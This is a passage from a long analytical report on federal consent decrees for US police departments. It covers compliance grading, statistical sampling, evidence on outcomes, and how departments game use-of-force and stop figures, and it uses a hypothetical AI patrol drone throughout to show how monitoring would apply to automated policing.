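The names of the grades can also mislead. In its release on the report for late 2025, the Chicago Police Department announced "some level of compliance" with 95% of the decree, followed by "operational compliance" with 25%. The department used "operational" for the grade Hickey calls full, but in Cleveland operational compliance is the grade below the top one. The city with the patrol drone could truthfully announce some level of compliance with 99% of its requirements before the drone had flown.

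### How much compliance is enough

Decrees seldom specify what level of performance counts as compliance, so someone still has to decide this after a monitor has gathered evidence of what officers do. Barge and colleagues describe two approaches to this decision that tend to go wrong.

Some monitors have relied on their own expertise to judge compliance. They read files, talk to commanders and announce whether the department complies, without explaining what would have changed the verdict. Critics call this "finger-in-the-wind" monitoring. Residents whose experience of the police was different have little reason to accept the verdict, and commanders can't tell what they need to fix. After the monitor leaves, nobody in the department knows how to continue the assessment. Judges normally apply a stated standard to evidence, so it is odd for a monitor acting on a judge's behalf not to use one.

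Other monitors set a percentage in advance as the pass mark. This is easy to understand, but it treats all failures alike. With a pass mark of 95%, a department whose officers followed the force policy in 96% of cases would pass even if someone had died in one of the remaining cases, while a department at 94% would fail even if it had found every failure itself and disciplined the officers. Under Baltimore's decree, compliance does not require any specific numerical test.

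Numbers are still useful. In New York, a court-appointed monitor oversees the police department's stop-and-frisk practices and sets numerical benchmarks. *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds* (Lane, 2026) reports that the department's specialised units missed nearly all of these benchmarks in 2025. Officers in these units mostly start encounters themselves instead of answering emergency calls. The monitor examined a sample of 603 stops and found that the units made unconstitutional stops at a higher rate than the rest of the department. A single citywide percentage would have partly hidden that difference, and a commander could have dismissed a general impression much more easily.

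Baltimore's monitors use percentages as a starting point. If officers follow a requirement in at least 95% of the cases where it applies, the monitors will find initial compliance (a score of 4d) unless other factors starkly indicate otherwise. Below 85%, they won't find it unless other factors definitively favour the department. Between 85% and 95%, the result depends on how serious the failures were, whether the department caught and corrected them itself, and whether it has been improving steadily.

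A department at 80% might therefore pass if its failures were minor, it had dealt with them and it had kept improving. One at 25% almost certainly would not, however much it had improved. The monitors give the percentages less weight when a requirement rarely applies, because a single case can change the score a lot.

This leaves much to the monitors' judgement, because nobody has specified how many serious failures outweigh a score of 96%. But the monitors have to give reasons, which the department and residents can dispute. The other factors also affect the results. In 2022 the monitors found that officers generally performed well on some requirements, but withheld a finding of compliance because the department was not systematically catching the exceptions.

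Self-correction probably deserves even more weight with the patrol drone, because the whole fleet runs the same software. If the software mistakes delivery riders for thieves, every drone keeps making that mistake until the operator notices it and the vendor fixes it for the whole fleet in an update.

A department can also meet a requirement without achieving its purpose. Several decrees require a board of senior officers to review uses of force. Federal law doesn't require such a board, and a department could hold the meetings as required while its officers kept using force unlawfully. Outcome measures, such as how often a frisk turns up a weapon, can reveal this kind of failure. For the patrol drone, an equivalent would be how often the officers it summons find that an offence has taken place. A compliance score can't show whether compliance reduces harm.

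### What a sample can show

Reviewing a single use of force can mean reading every report, listening to the interviews and watching video from several cameras. Baltimore recorded 3,761 uses of force from 2018 to 2020, and nine reviewers examined 545 of them. To draw conclusions about the rest, a monitor has to pick the cases at random. If the department chooses the cases, or the monitor takes whichever are easiest to get, the sample may differ from the rest in ways nobody can measure.

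Even a random sample gives only a range. Researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure about 95 times in 100. Barge and colleagues calculate that for a department with 500 misconduct investigations, a monitor needs to review 218 to get within five percentage points of the true figure with 95% confidence. If the monitor accepts 90% confidence and a margin of ten points, 60 is enough.

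Suppose a monitor draws 100 force reports at random from several thousand and finds that 92 comply. The score falls between Baltimore's thresholds, but the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 96%, so the true rate could be close to the lower threshold or above the upper one. Baltimore's monitors reviewed even fewer cases, only 68 to 89 a year at each of the two lower levels of force. If 368 of 400 reports complied, which is also 92%, the interval would narrow to about 89% to 94% and exclude both thresholds, but the monitor would have to pay for four times as many reviews.

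A random sample also contains few of the worst cases, because they are rare. In 2018 Baltimore officers used force 1,525 times, and only 25 incidents were at the most serious level, which includes deadly force. The monitors reviewed 189 cases from that year, including every case at the top level and a separate sample from each of the two lower levels. A single random sample of 189 would probably have included about three of the most serious cases. When the monitors calculated figures for force as a whole, they gave the most serious cases less weight so that the extra reviews would not distort the result.

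The patrol drone's worst failures would be harder to find, because nobody would have separated them from the other encounters. Suppose the monitor checks 300 encounters at random and finds no severe failure, meaning that the drone never followed the wrong person or summoned officers about one. If the true rate of severe failure were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample (0.99^300). A clean sample of 300 therefore can't rule out a rate of just under 1%, which would affect nearly 1,000 people a year.

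As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is three divided by the sample size. To lower that limit to 0.1%, or 100 people a year, the monitor would have to check about 3,000 encounters and find no failures.

Monthly software updates make this worse, because 300 checks spread over twelve versions leave only 25 for each. If a version failed in 5% of its 8,300 encounters, it would wrong about 415 people that month, and there would be more than a one-in-four chance that 25 checks found no failures. If a version failed only eight times, the monitor would need to check about 2,600 encounters to be 95% sure of finding at least one failure.

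The usual sample sizes barely reflect this, because they hardly grow with the number of cases. For a margin of five points, Barge and colleagues give 323 reviews for 2,000 cases and 377 for 20,000. By the same formula, the drone's 100,000 encounters would need 383. A five-point margin is 25 files in 500 investigations, but 5,000 people in 100,000 encounters. The margin shrinks as compliance approaches 100%, but at 99% it is still about one point, or 1,000 people.

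### Checking every encounter

The patrol drone could record each encounter in full: its position, the video, what the software detected, the orders it gave and whether the pilot stepped in. For any rule that can be expressed in terms of that log, a computer could check all 100,000 encounters, so the monitor wouldn't need a sample. It could find every time the drone followed someone for more than ten minutes, or gave an order without first announcing that it belonged to the police. The monitor could also compare neighbourhoods, or check a new version of the software within days of its release.

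Baltimore's thresholds would make little sense for such a system. A compliance rate of 95% would mean 5,000 failures a year, and the monitor would know about each one. The court would do better to limit the number of people affected by each kind of failure. The limit should be much lower for following the wrong person home than for announcing an order too quietly. The monitor should still weigh whether the operator caught the failures, or the limits would become another rigid pass mark.

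Even a complete and unaltered log records only what the software detected and did. If the software flagged a man as a car thief when he was searching for his own keys, the log would show a suspected theft and a drone that followed all the rules. To find the mistake, someone would have to watch the video or ask the man. Barge and colleagues similarly point out that a database can show when a misconduct investigation began and how long it took, but not whether it was fair.

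The log would also leave out everyone the drone ignored. If it followed teenagers who loitered by parked cars but not adults who did the same, the recorded encounters would show only teenagers loitering. To discover the difference, the monitor would need some of the drone's ordinary footage of people it ignored, and keeping that footage intrudes on their privacy.

Another program could do much of the reviewing. Suppose it catches 95% of wrongful encounters and wrongly flags 2% of proper ones. If 1,000 of the 100,000 encounters are wrongful, it will flag 950 of them along with 1,980 proper ones. People would then have to review 2,930 cases instead of 100,000, though about two-thirds would be false alarms. The 50 wrongful encounters it misses are a bigger problem, because they are among the 97,070 it passed, and a random check of 300 of those would find none of them about 86% of the time. If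 the drone's vendor also built the checking program, the drone and the program might well make the same mistakes. Measuring the program's error rates would also require a set of encounters that people had already judged.

In Baltimore's review, reviewers judged each case using a structured form and asked what a reasonable officer would have done with the information available at the time. When the evidence didn't settle a question, they marked it "unable to determine" and explained why. When the department had failed to produce a required document, they counted questions about its contents as failures, so the department gained nothing from leaving it out. They discussed the most seriously deficient cases with the police and the Justice Department, who agreed with most of their conclusions. The reviewers didn't change their findings where there was disagreement.

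Reviewers who had found a basic failure, such as unnecessary force, could look at the case again and change their answers before those discussions. Rechecking only the failures can only reduce their number, so it would be better to recheck some of the passes as well. Reviewers can also differ in how strict they are. Barge and colleagues suggest having all of them judge the same few test cases first and comparing the results.

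People also decide which cases count as serious. The Baltimore Consent Decree Monitoring Team planned to review every use of force classified at the top level. Its sampling plan lists 18 such incidents in 2020, but its summary of the department's data lists 23, out of the same total of 934. Somebody presumably reclassified a few incidents between the two counts. A promise to check every serious failure by the patrol drone would likewise depend on who decided which failures were serious, and when.

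For the patrol drone, a workable arrangement would be for software to check every encounter and for people to judge all those it flagged, plus a random 300 of those it passed from each monthly version. At the error rates above, people would judge about 6,500 cases a year. At twenty minutes each, this would take roughly 2,200 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Having two people judge every case independently would double the hours.

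## Whether supervision changes police conduct

Residents mainly want to know whether the police wrongly stop, injure or kill fewer people, and a monitor's finding that officers follow every rule in a decree does not show this. Walker found no comprehensive study of the federal programme's impact, even on a single department. Most existing studies measure one outcome, such as killings, lawsuits or crime. They suggest that supervision probably reduces misconduct somewhat, at least while a monitor is in place, but the estimates are uncertain and some cities are clear exceptions.

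### The selection problem

The investigations that lead to supervision often follow a run of shootings, complaints or lawsuits. Part of that run may be bad luck, in which case the figures would tend to improve even if nobody did anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If 900 identical police departments each shot an average of ten people a year, with the number varying only by chance, about 75 of them would shoot 15 or more in any given year. If the government investigated those 75 and then did nothing, their shootings would probably fall by more than a third the next year, because they would go back to averaging ten. Someone who only compared shootings before and after the investigation would credit it with the entire fall.

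Other events, as well as luck, can make the effect of supervision hard to isolate. A scandal that attracts federal investigators may also lead to protests, private lawsuits and a new police chief, all of which can change how officers behave. Researchers may credit supervision with reforms that a city had already begun, or blame it for crime that rose after a riot.

Researchers try to deal with this by comparing changes in supervised departments with changes in other departments over the same years. This works only if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without supervision. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups were changing in similar ways before supervision began. Choosing departments by lottery would solve the problem, but the Justice Department doesn't choose them that way.

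### Killings by police

In 2020 the criminologist Li Sian Goh published the first study of how federal intervention affects the number of people killed by police. She followed more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, including 36 that had some form of federal intervention. She took her counts of deaths from Fatal Encounters, an independent database that draws on news reports, public records and crowdsourcing.

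Deaths fell by 27% after the Justice Department opened an investigation and by 29% when a court appointed a monitor. Consent decrees without a monitor made no significant difference. Deaths rose by 85% after an unenforceable technical assistance letter.

In the abstract of her journal article, Goh reports little evidence that decrees aimed at the use of force reduce killings, but some evidence that other interventions affect them. In a later summary for a London School of Economics blog, she emphasises the 29% fall. The two accounts are compatible, because the abstract concerns the decrees themselves and the 29% fall concerns monitors, but someone who read only one could easily misunderstand the findings.

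The 29% figure is also uncertain because, as Lehman (2023) describes in *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*, the full study has two weaknesses. First, without New York, the estimate is about the same size but no longer statistically significant. New York had a monitor but no consent decree, and its monitor oversees stops and frisks, so a fall in killings there might have had little to do with the monitor. Second, the study contains some evidence that departments with monitors had different trends before the monitors arrived, as expected from the selection problem.

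Goh counted both people whom officers shot and people who died in other ways, such as during police pursuits. A new policy on car chases could therefore change her figures even if officers used their guns no differently. Fatal Encounters also records some deaths that few people would call killings by police. *On the challenges associated with the study of police use of deadly force in the United States* praises another research team for excluding 1,670 suicides, accidents and vehicle collisions from its main analysis.

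The 85% rise in killings after letters is a reason to be careful with all of these numbers. Goh suggests that departments may have seen a letter as a minor penalty and carried on as before, but that should have left killings about where they were. Other factors probably contributed to the rise, and may also have affected the cities where killings fell.

It is still plausible that a monitor makes a difference, since without one nobody outside the department regularly checks what officers do. The study gives some support to appointing a monitor, but its result is too fragile for anyone to promise a city 29% fewer deaths.

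Some of the benefit may come from rules that a city could adopt without a court. Chovatia (2025), in a student paper from Duke University, studied seven reforms in 94 large American cities. Chokehold bans, de-escalation policies and comprehensive reporting rules were associated with fewer police shootings when cities adopted them together. The results for killings were more mixed.

Other effects may take too long for most studies to detect. *The Impact of Affirmative Action Litigation on Police Killings of Civilians* (2024) found that the threat of lawsuits over police hiring reduced killings of non-white civilians in the long run, and that the police departments involved were more diverse 25 years after the litigation. Goh's data cover 17 years, and many departments had been under supervision for only a few of those years.

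### Lawsuits

Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police Consent Decrees and Section 1983 Civil Rights Litigation*, studied lawsuits under the main federal law that lets people sue officials for violating their rights. Because the 23 jurisdictions in their sample came under decrees in different years, they could compare departments already under a decree with departments that would enter one later. This is fairer than a comparison with ordinary departments, but it doesn't remove regression to the mean, because each department may still have entered its decree when its problems were at their worst.

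According to Lehman, civil rights filings fell by 23% to 43%, depending on the statistical model. Among departments that had completed their decrees by 2008, the fall was about as large but not statistically significant. Improving Police's *Federal consent decrees do they work* (2017) quotes a press report that the reduction usually occurred while the decree was in effect. Powell and colleagues conclude only that federal intervention "may be associated with modest reductions" in the risk of a suit.

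Lawsuits are an indirect measure of misconduct, and the Crime and Justice Research Alliance notes that the results don't cover other kinds of police misbehaviour. A lawsuit requires someone who is willing to sue and usually a lawyer who expects to win. A decree could make both easier to find by publicising misconduct, and the additional suits would hide a real improvement. But a department that stops fewer people will probably face fewer suits even if it treats each person it stops as badly as before.

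### Seattle's 60% fall in serious force

Studies of individual police agencies have found mixed results. In Joshua Chanin's research on five agencies, summarised by Lehman, uses of force, shootings and allegations against officers declined in Cincinnati and Los Angeles. Force and complaints stayed flat in Washington, DC, and Prince George's County, Maryland, and rose in Pittsburgh after the decree ended. Chanin (2015) found that gains were hard to sustain once federal oversight stopped.

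Seattle is one of the best-known successes. When a judge ended its decree in September 2025, KUOW's *Seattle Police released from federal oversight* (2025) repeated the finding that serious force had fallen by 60% by 2017. The number comes from the Seattle Police Monitor's *Ninth Systemic Assessment* (2017). The Justice Department had received 1,230 reports of force for the 28 months before April 2011. The monitor counted 487 incidents of moderate or serious force in the 28 months from July 2014.

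The monitor acknowledged several problems with this comparison. Seattle's old reporting rule only roughly matches the newer categories of moderate and serious force. Officers often failed to report force before the decree, so the real decrease could be larger. The monitor also said it could not tell from the figures how much of the decrease was due to training.

The real fall could also be smaller because the earlier figure counts reports and the later one counts incidents, and several officers may use force in one incident. In the later period, officers used force of all kinds 4,272 times in 2,385 incidents, about 1.8 times per incident. If each earlier report covered one officer's use of force and the ratio was the same, the 1,230 reports would represent about 690 incidents, and serious force would have fallen by about 30%.

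The figures from the monitored period are easier to compare with each other. Incidents of moderate and serious force fell 20%, from 271 in the first 14 months to 216 in the next 14. Most of these incidents involved moderate force, and the monthly decline in moderate force was not quite statistically significant. The monitor also found that officers' injuries had not increased and that crime, by most measures, had not risen. These findings make it more likely that the department had improved, although the monitor had no comparison city.

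Only 15 of the 487 incidents were shootings by officers. With twice as many shootings, the total would still have fallen by 59%. *DOJ Intervention Didn't Stop Seattle's Police Violence*, an article on the left-wing news site Truthout, reports that Seattle police killed more people during the decree years. This and the 60% fall can both be true because killings are a small part of serious force.

Drawing on interviews, court filings and public reports, Rosenthal (2021) concluded in *The Seattle Consent Decree* that the city had substantively reformed its policies and practices on force. He was less sure that the department's culture had changed. In 2020 its officers used tear gas and blast balls against crowds protesting the murder of George Floyd, and the city later admitted that it had been unprepared for protests on that scale. The court could learn little about how the department would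 handle such protests from years of figures on ordinary patrols. Carter (2024) reported in *Seattle police use of force nears all-time lows* that serious and deadly force had fallen over the previous three years, but total force had risen slightly and racial disparities persisted.

### When officers do less

Use of force, complaints and lawsuits can all fall because officers deal with fewer people. Whether this is an improvement depends on which encounters they avoid and what happens to crime.

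In *Policing the Police*, Devi and Fryer (2020) examined 27 investigations of city police departments. For each city, they used data from other cities to build a "synthetic control", an estimate of what would have happened without an investigation. They then compared crime in the city with that estimate over the following two years.

The results depended on whether the investigation followed a "viral" incident, meaning a use of deadly force against a Black civilian that attracted national attention. After the 22 investigations that did not, there were about 6 fewer homicides per 100,000 residents over two years than in the comparison cities. After the other five, in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Riverside and Ferguson, there were about 21 more per 100,000, or 893 extra homicides in total.

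Devi and Fryer think the most likely reason is that officers abruptly did less policing. In Chicago, police recorded 1,132 contacts with civilians on the day before the investigation was announced and 359 on a day three weeks later. In Riverside, pedestrian and traffic stops fell by 54% in the following month. In the cities without a viral incident, investigations did not affect the amount of policing.

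Devi and Fryer tested whether the incidents and protests, rather than the investigations, caused the rise in crime. They found no jump in crime in cities that had a viral shooting but no investigation, or after earlier controversial shootings in Baltimore, Chicago and Cincinnati. But five cities is a very small sample, and they say they can't tell from their data whether future investigations would have the same effect.

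Chicago is especially hard to interpret because its police agreed with the American Civil Liberties Union to restrict street stops in August 2015, a few months before the investigation. Lehman notes that at least one analysis attributes the rise in homicides to this agreement.

Seattle's 2011 investigation took place without much public outrage. Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, found that officers initiated 24% fewer stops during the investigation. Serious crime did not detectably rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2% to 3%. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops had made up 55% of officer-initiated stops but accounted for more than 90% of the reduction.

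The cuts were largest in minority neighbourhoods, where the stops officers gave up seem to have been less likely to lead to an arrest. Many of those stops were probably unnecessary. Officers also seem to have become more careful about paperwork, since their arrest reports grew by 42 words, or 26%. But Campbell had no data on complaints, so the study can't show whether officers treated people any better in the stops they still made.

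Campbell also cites Ba and Rivera (2024), who found that oversight without public outrage can reduce misconduct without reducing police activity. The evidence therefore suggests that opening an investigation during a public crisis can be dangerous, but it doesn't support a general claim that scrutiny of the police raises crime. It also suggests that a court should monitor how much policing officers do as well as how they behave.

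### Two critical reports

Lehman and PORAC, the police association, argue that decrees deliver too little. Lehman wrote his report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that also lists Fryer as a fellow. PORAC represents officers, who have to work under the decrees. These ties don't make them wrong, but both rely on before-and-after comparisons, which need checking.

Lehman found little improvement in Chicago after its decree took effect in March 2019. Killings by police had been falling since about 2015 but barely changed after the decree. Use-of-force reports fell from an average of 381 a month to 337. Complaints rose from 80 or 90 a week to just over 100, and residents' trust in the police went from 5.8 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale.

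These comparisons are weak. The figures on use of force before the decree cover only 14 months, and Covid sharply reduced police activity a year after the decree began. Lehman acknowledges that complaints may have risen because the city had changed how it collected them. He also accepts that he has no control group, but replies that the decree was supposed to improve matters, not just stop them getting worse. Residents can fairly hold the city to that standard, but it doesn't tell us whether the decree had an effect, since conduct might have deteriorated without it.

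Lehman was also judging the decree early. By mid-2022 Chicago was in full compliance with 23 of 503 applicable paragraphs, so he was mostly testing reforms that officers had not yet been shown to follow. The result also depends on the starting date, because killings fell sharply after the federal investigation opened in 2015 but barely changed after 2019. Lehman takes the earlier fall as a sign that the decree may have been redundant. The investigation might have caused part of that fall, but so might the protests, the city's own reforms or the decline in stops.

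PORAC compared crime in the three years before and after decrees in Seattle, New Orleans, Albuquerque and Cleveland, leaving out the year each decree began. It reports violent and property crime separately for each city. Seven of the eight figures rose, by 7% to 34%, and one fell by 21%. The share of crimes that police solved mostly fell. PORAC blames the decrees for discouraging officers from making stops, arrests and searches.

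PORAC used no comparison cities and doesn't explain why it chose these four. Violent crime rose across the country in 2015 and 2016, and the "after" period for each of the four includes at least one of those years. The national rise was only a few per cent a year, so it can't account for the largest increases, but a fair test would have subtracted it. PORAC's comparison for Albuquerque also ends in 2017, so it leaves out the fall in crime that the department's own statistics show after that, while the decree was still in force.

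A bigger limitation is that crime and clearance rates don't measure how police treat people. PORAC is right that monitors should pay more attention to results, but its comparisons contain no figures for use of force, wrongful stops or complaints.

### Albuquerque

Albuquerque shows how far compliance with a decree can diverge from outcomes. The city agreed to its decree in 2014, after the Justice Department found a pattern of excessive force. In November 2023 its monitor reported 94% compliance at the operational level, the highest grade used there. The report followed a year in which officers shot or shot at a record 18 people and killed ten of them, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Monitor praises APD progress but warns of top-brass mishandling police shootings*.

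In May 2024 Albuquerque announced full compliance. Its police had killed more people per head in 2023 than any other sizeable American force, according to figures from the research group Mapping Police Violence, reported by the local news organisation Searchlight New Mexico. The department counted 24 police shootings from 2015 to 2017, or eight a year. A rise from about eight a year to 18 would seldom happen by chance, although one year's numbers can mislead.

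Most of the requirements concerned how the department worked, and much of that had improved by 2023. Other uses of force had fallen since 2017, and the monitor praised the officers who investigated force. But senior commanders could still overrule them. In November 2022, officers killed Jesus Crosby, who was having a mental health crisis and holding nail clippers outside police headquarters. A force investigator found that the shooting had violated policy, but a commander and most of the review board reversed the finding. The monitor called this "a grave and substantial malfeasance" and said it was the second such case in a year.

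A compliance percentage gives little weight to a failure like that. Twelve of the 15 paragraphs still outstanding in November 2023 concerned civilian oversight, so the decisions to clear fatal shootings hardly affected the score. Peter Cubra, a lawyer who advocates for people with mental disabilities, had asked the monitor and the Justice Department to review every police shooting of someone in that group. He said they refused because most shootings of other people complied with policy. Reviewers who reason this way can miss bad results for the people most at risk because results for most residents are good.

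Even the count of police shootings was unreliable. Searchlight New Mexico found that the monitor had reported 77 for 2018, when there were ten. The same table, including the 77, had already appeared in a report on the three previous years.

A judge could not have learned from the compliance score that shootings were at a record high. Still, none of this proves that the decree failed, because shootings might have risen even more without it, and the objection to Lehman's Chicago figures applies here too.

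### What to measure before the patrol drone flies

A city needs to choose a patrol drone's outcome measures before the first flight, because it can't collect a baseline afterwards. Federal officials had this problem with police departments. PBS reported that the officials met with police chiefs in 2010, more than a decade after the first decree, and concluded that they had no universal way to measure the effect of their interventions and needed better data.

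There are no drone encounters to count before launch, so the baseline has to describe what happens to residents when officers do the same work. Five measures would cover most of what matters:

| Outcome measure | Baseline to collect before launch |
|---|---|
| People whom police or the drone stop, follow or order to do something | Officers' stops and follows in the same districts |
| Wrongful encounters, as a number and as a share of the total | A random sample of officers' encounters, judged by the reviewers who will later judge the drone's |
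| Force and injuries, including by officers the drone summons | At least a year of records under the definitions that will apply after launch |
| Residents' experience of the police | A survey that the city will repeat with the same questions |
| Serious crime and emergency calls | Several years of records, for districts with and without the drone |

The city should break down each measure by neighbourhood, race and age, and by whether the person was in a mental health crisis. Complaints are worth recording too, but they are a poor main measure because an app that makes complaining easier would make the drone look worse.

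The vendor would advertise the error rate, but the court should also see how many people the errors affect, because a drone makes each encounter easier and so can make encounters more frequent. Suppose officers used to have 20,000 such encounters a year and got 3% of them wrong, affecting 600 people. If the drone has 100,000 and gets 1% wrong, the error rate has fallen by two-thirds, but 1,000 people a year are now wrongly followed, ordered about or reported to officers.

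To measure the drone's effect, a city could pair similar districts and randomly choose which of each pair gets the drone for the first year. If the city instead launched it where crime had just spiked, as it will be tempted to do, crime would probably fall anyway and people would wrongly credit the drone. Police researchers have never been able to randomly assign consent decrees, but a city can decide where its drones fly. It would have to watch for effects that cross district lines, for example if drone alerts repeatedly draw officers away from the district next door.

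The software is updated monthly, so the trial's result would be an average over twelve versions, and the last may be much better or worse than the first. The vendor could freeze the software for the year, apart from urgent fixes, or the city could run the old and new versions side by side whenever there is a major change. If no large protests happen during the trial, the city will have no evidence about how the drone behaves over a crowd, and should keep it away from crowds until it has tested that separately.

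A year's trial still can't show whether the drone affects the rarest and worst outcomes, deaths and serious injuries. If officers seriously injured four people in the drone's districts and two in the others, chance could easily explain the difference. Someone independent of both the police and the vendor should therefore investigate every death and serious injury that follows a drone encounter. Before launch, the city should also decide how many such cases would ground the drone, whatever its compliance score.

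## How use-of-force figures are gamed

Metric gaming means improving a reported figure without improving the conduct behind it. Police departments have many chances to do this because officers write most of the records that a monitor uses to judge them. An officer who hits someone fills in a form, a sergeant reviews it, and the department counts the forms.

If a department reports 1,000 uses of force one year and 700 the next, a judge who sees only the totals can't tell why the number fell. Officers may have used less force, or they may have used as much as before and reported less of it. The department may have changed its rules on what officers must report, or a computer fault may have lost some of the reports.

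Intentions are also hard to prove. A missing report lowers the count whether the officer was hiding something or wanted to leave work on time. The reason still affects which remedy will work, because training helps officers who misunderstand a rule but not those who are evading it.

### Changed definitions and downgraded incidents

Most departments sort force into levels. Suppose a department recorded 1,000 incidents, 300 of them at the lowest level, such as a twisted wrist that caused brief pain. If it stopped counting that level, its total would fall 30%, to 700, even though officers behaved as before.

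A department may have a good reason for such a change, like sparing officers paperwork on trivial incidents. In that case it should announce the change and recalculate the earlier year under the new rule, which gives 700 for both years. It is gaming the figure if it keeps the old total and announces a 30% reduction in force.

A monitor can catch this by looking at each level of force separately, because real improvement would seldom eliminate one level and leave the others unchanged. The share of serious incidents would also rise. If 50 of the original incidents were serious, their share would go from 5% to 7% only because the total had shrunk.

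Downgrading is harder to spot because the total number of recorded incidents stays the same. If officers recorded 20 of 50 serious incidents as minor, serious force would appear to fall by 40%. A monitor would have to review the incidents themselves to detect this.

### New York's unreported stops

Some of the best evidence on missing and downgraded records comes from New York and concerns police stops rather than force. A federal court ruled in 2013 that the city's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional, and officers must report every stop. The temptation to leave out a stop is much the same as with force, because an unlawful stop is unlikely to count against an officer if nobody reports it.

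CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), a court-approved study by a university institute, compared officers' stop reports with body-camera recordings from two months of 2022. Graduate students screened the recordings, and a team of retired judges decided whether officers had stopped anyone. Two judges had to agree before an unreported stop counted. In encounters that officers had labelled or reported as stops, they filed no report for 23% of the people they stopped.

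The judges also reviewed encounters that officers had labelled as less than a stop. New York's courts recognise four levels of street encounter, from a request for information up to an arrest, and each level requires stronger grounds than the one below. A stop is the third level and requires reasonable suspicion of a crime. If an officer labels a stop as a lower level and files no stop report, the department is unlikely to review it. The judges found at least one stop in 3% of these lower-level encounters. Officers recorded roughly 200,000 such encounters in the two months, so 3% would mean about 6,000 with an unreported stop.

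It isn't clear how much of this underreporting was deliberate. The judges found 71% of unreported stops constitutional, and 72% of reported ones. If officers had mainly been hiding their worst stops, the share for unreported stops should have been lower, so many omissions probably came from carelessness or confusion about what counts as a stop. But the comparison covers only stops that a camera recorded, and an officer who wanted to hide a stop could have left the camera off.

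The court's monitor found that officers had failed to report 18% of the stops in an audit for the last quarter of 2025, down from 27% a year earlier (Denerstein, 2026, *Monitor's Thirty-Second Report*). The 18% is seven stops out of 38, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 33%, so the improvement could be due to chance. The audit leaves out stops that officers made with their cameras off, because nobody can accurately estimate how many there were.

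Missing reports also cast doubt on other figures. Denerstein found that 91% of reported stops in the same quarter were lawful. If officers reported only 82% of their stops and every unreported stop was unlawful, the lawful share of all stops would be about 75%. If the unreported stops resembled the reported ones, as they did in 2022, it would still be about 91%.

In late 2024 the NYPD reviewed body-camera videos from southern Brooklyn and found that stop reports were missing, according to the NYPD Monitor's *Monitor's 2025 End of Year Report* (2026). The Monitor noted that all but one of the officers involved in the undocumented stops belonged to specialised teams. If officers had simply forgotten to file reports, the omissions would probably have been spread more evenly among them. But these teams mostly start encounters themselves, so there is often no emergency call on file to show that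 a report is missing.

An entire unit can also be missing from the figures. The Queens Eagle's *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds* reported that the department had not audited stops by its citywide Community Response Team since March 2023. In September 2025 the department merged similar borough teams into a citywide command that its routine audits didn't cover, and it resumed auditing the team only in March 2026. For the last quarter of 2025, the department's auditors found that at 94% of commands, more than 85% of stops were lawful, but that figure excluded this unit. Leaving it out made the department look better, whether or not anyone intended that. Denerstein added 55 of the team's stops to the monitor's own sample for that quarter.

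### Supervisors who approve nearly everything

A department can produce a misleading figure even from accurate reports if nobody reviews them properly. New York has four sets of reviewers, and their findings for the last quarter of 2025 differ widely. The table gives the share each judged unlawful.

| Reviewer | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's supervisor | 2% | 8% | 8% |
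| The officer's command, in its own audit | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| The department's quality assurance section | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| The court's monitor | 9% | 24% | 25% |

The monitor found unlawful searches three times as often as supervisors did. They may not have reviewed exactly the same encounters, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. In a 2022 study, supervisors and retired judges reviewed the same 1,178 reported stops. Supervisors found that officers had lacked reasonable suspicion in 11 of them, while the judges found the same in 117, according to CUNY ISLG.

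Supervisors may lack legal training or time, or may not want to fault people they work with every day. Whatever the reason, a department that published only its supervisors' findings would look far better than it was. The quality assurance section's findings were closer to the monitor's on stops than on frisks and searches. A department's own auditors can therefore help, but a court would still need to check their work.

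### Albuquerque's "Counter-CASA" effect

Albuquerque's decree is called the Court-Approved Settlement Agreement, or CASA. In 2020 the city's monitor, James Ginger, described signs of a "Counter-CASA" effect, meaning that parts of the police department were working against the agreement. According to Awad's *APD report reveals systemic failures in police reform*, Ginger found officers who did not report force or misconduct, and supervisors and commanders who "simply fail to 'notice' serious violations" of policy.

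A supervisor can overlook a serious violation and record a minor one instead. Suppose an officer punches a handcuffed man and hands in the report two days late. If the sergeant faults only the late report, the department records a violation and a reprimand, but its count of unjustified force doesn't rise. A monitor who only counts findings against officers won't notice, because the total is the same as if the sergeant had faulted the punch. To catch this, someone outside the chain of command has to watch the video and judge the case again. Commanders can also overturn a serious finding, as they did after Albuquerque officers killed Jesus Crosby in 2022.

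City leaders blamed the problems of 2020 on the former police chief, Mike Geier, whom the mayor had just replaced. Geier said the mayor had forced him out despite his efforts at reform. Ginger's next report, which covered August 2020 to January 2021, still found no real progress, which suggests that Geier was not the whole problem.

During those six months, the department failed to investigate 60% of its use-of-force cases, according to abq.news. Its agreement with the police union required it to finish investigations within 90 days, or 120 with an extension. In 54 cases someone had gone to hospital or died, and the department finished investigating only 4% of these, about two cases, within 90 days.

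Unfinished cases can make a department look better because they produce no findings. Suppose officers use force 1,000 times and 100 of those uses are unjustified. If the department investigates a random 400 cases, it will find about 40 violations. It could report 40 violations in 1,000 uses of force, or 4%, when the true rate is 10%. Dividing by the 400 cases it investigated would give roughly the true rate. But that figure would also be too low if investigators chose the easy cases and left the worst ones until the deadline had passed.

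Albuquerque finished almost none of its most serious cases on time. The police chief attributed the delays to internal affairs having ten investigators when it needed 24. A shortage like that would cause delays, but a short-staffed department can still put its most serious cases first, and the city was responsible for hiring the investigators. The evidence fits a mixture of neglect and resistance better than a shortage alone, though it doesn't show how much there was of each.

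In February 2021 the city and the Justice Department agreed to create an outside team to help with force investigations. According to Dinelli (2022), in *APD External Force Investigation Team Files Third Quarterly Report*, the agreement suspended a proceeding on whether the city was in contempt of court for wilfully violating the decree. The police had planned to clear their backlog by May 2022, but that month the team reported that about 45% of force investigations still fell short of the required standard, and 667 backlogged cases were on hold. More staff didn't solve the problem quickly, partly because the investigations themselves were often poor.

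### Checking reports against a second source

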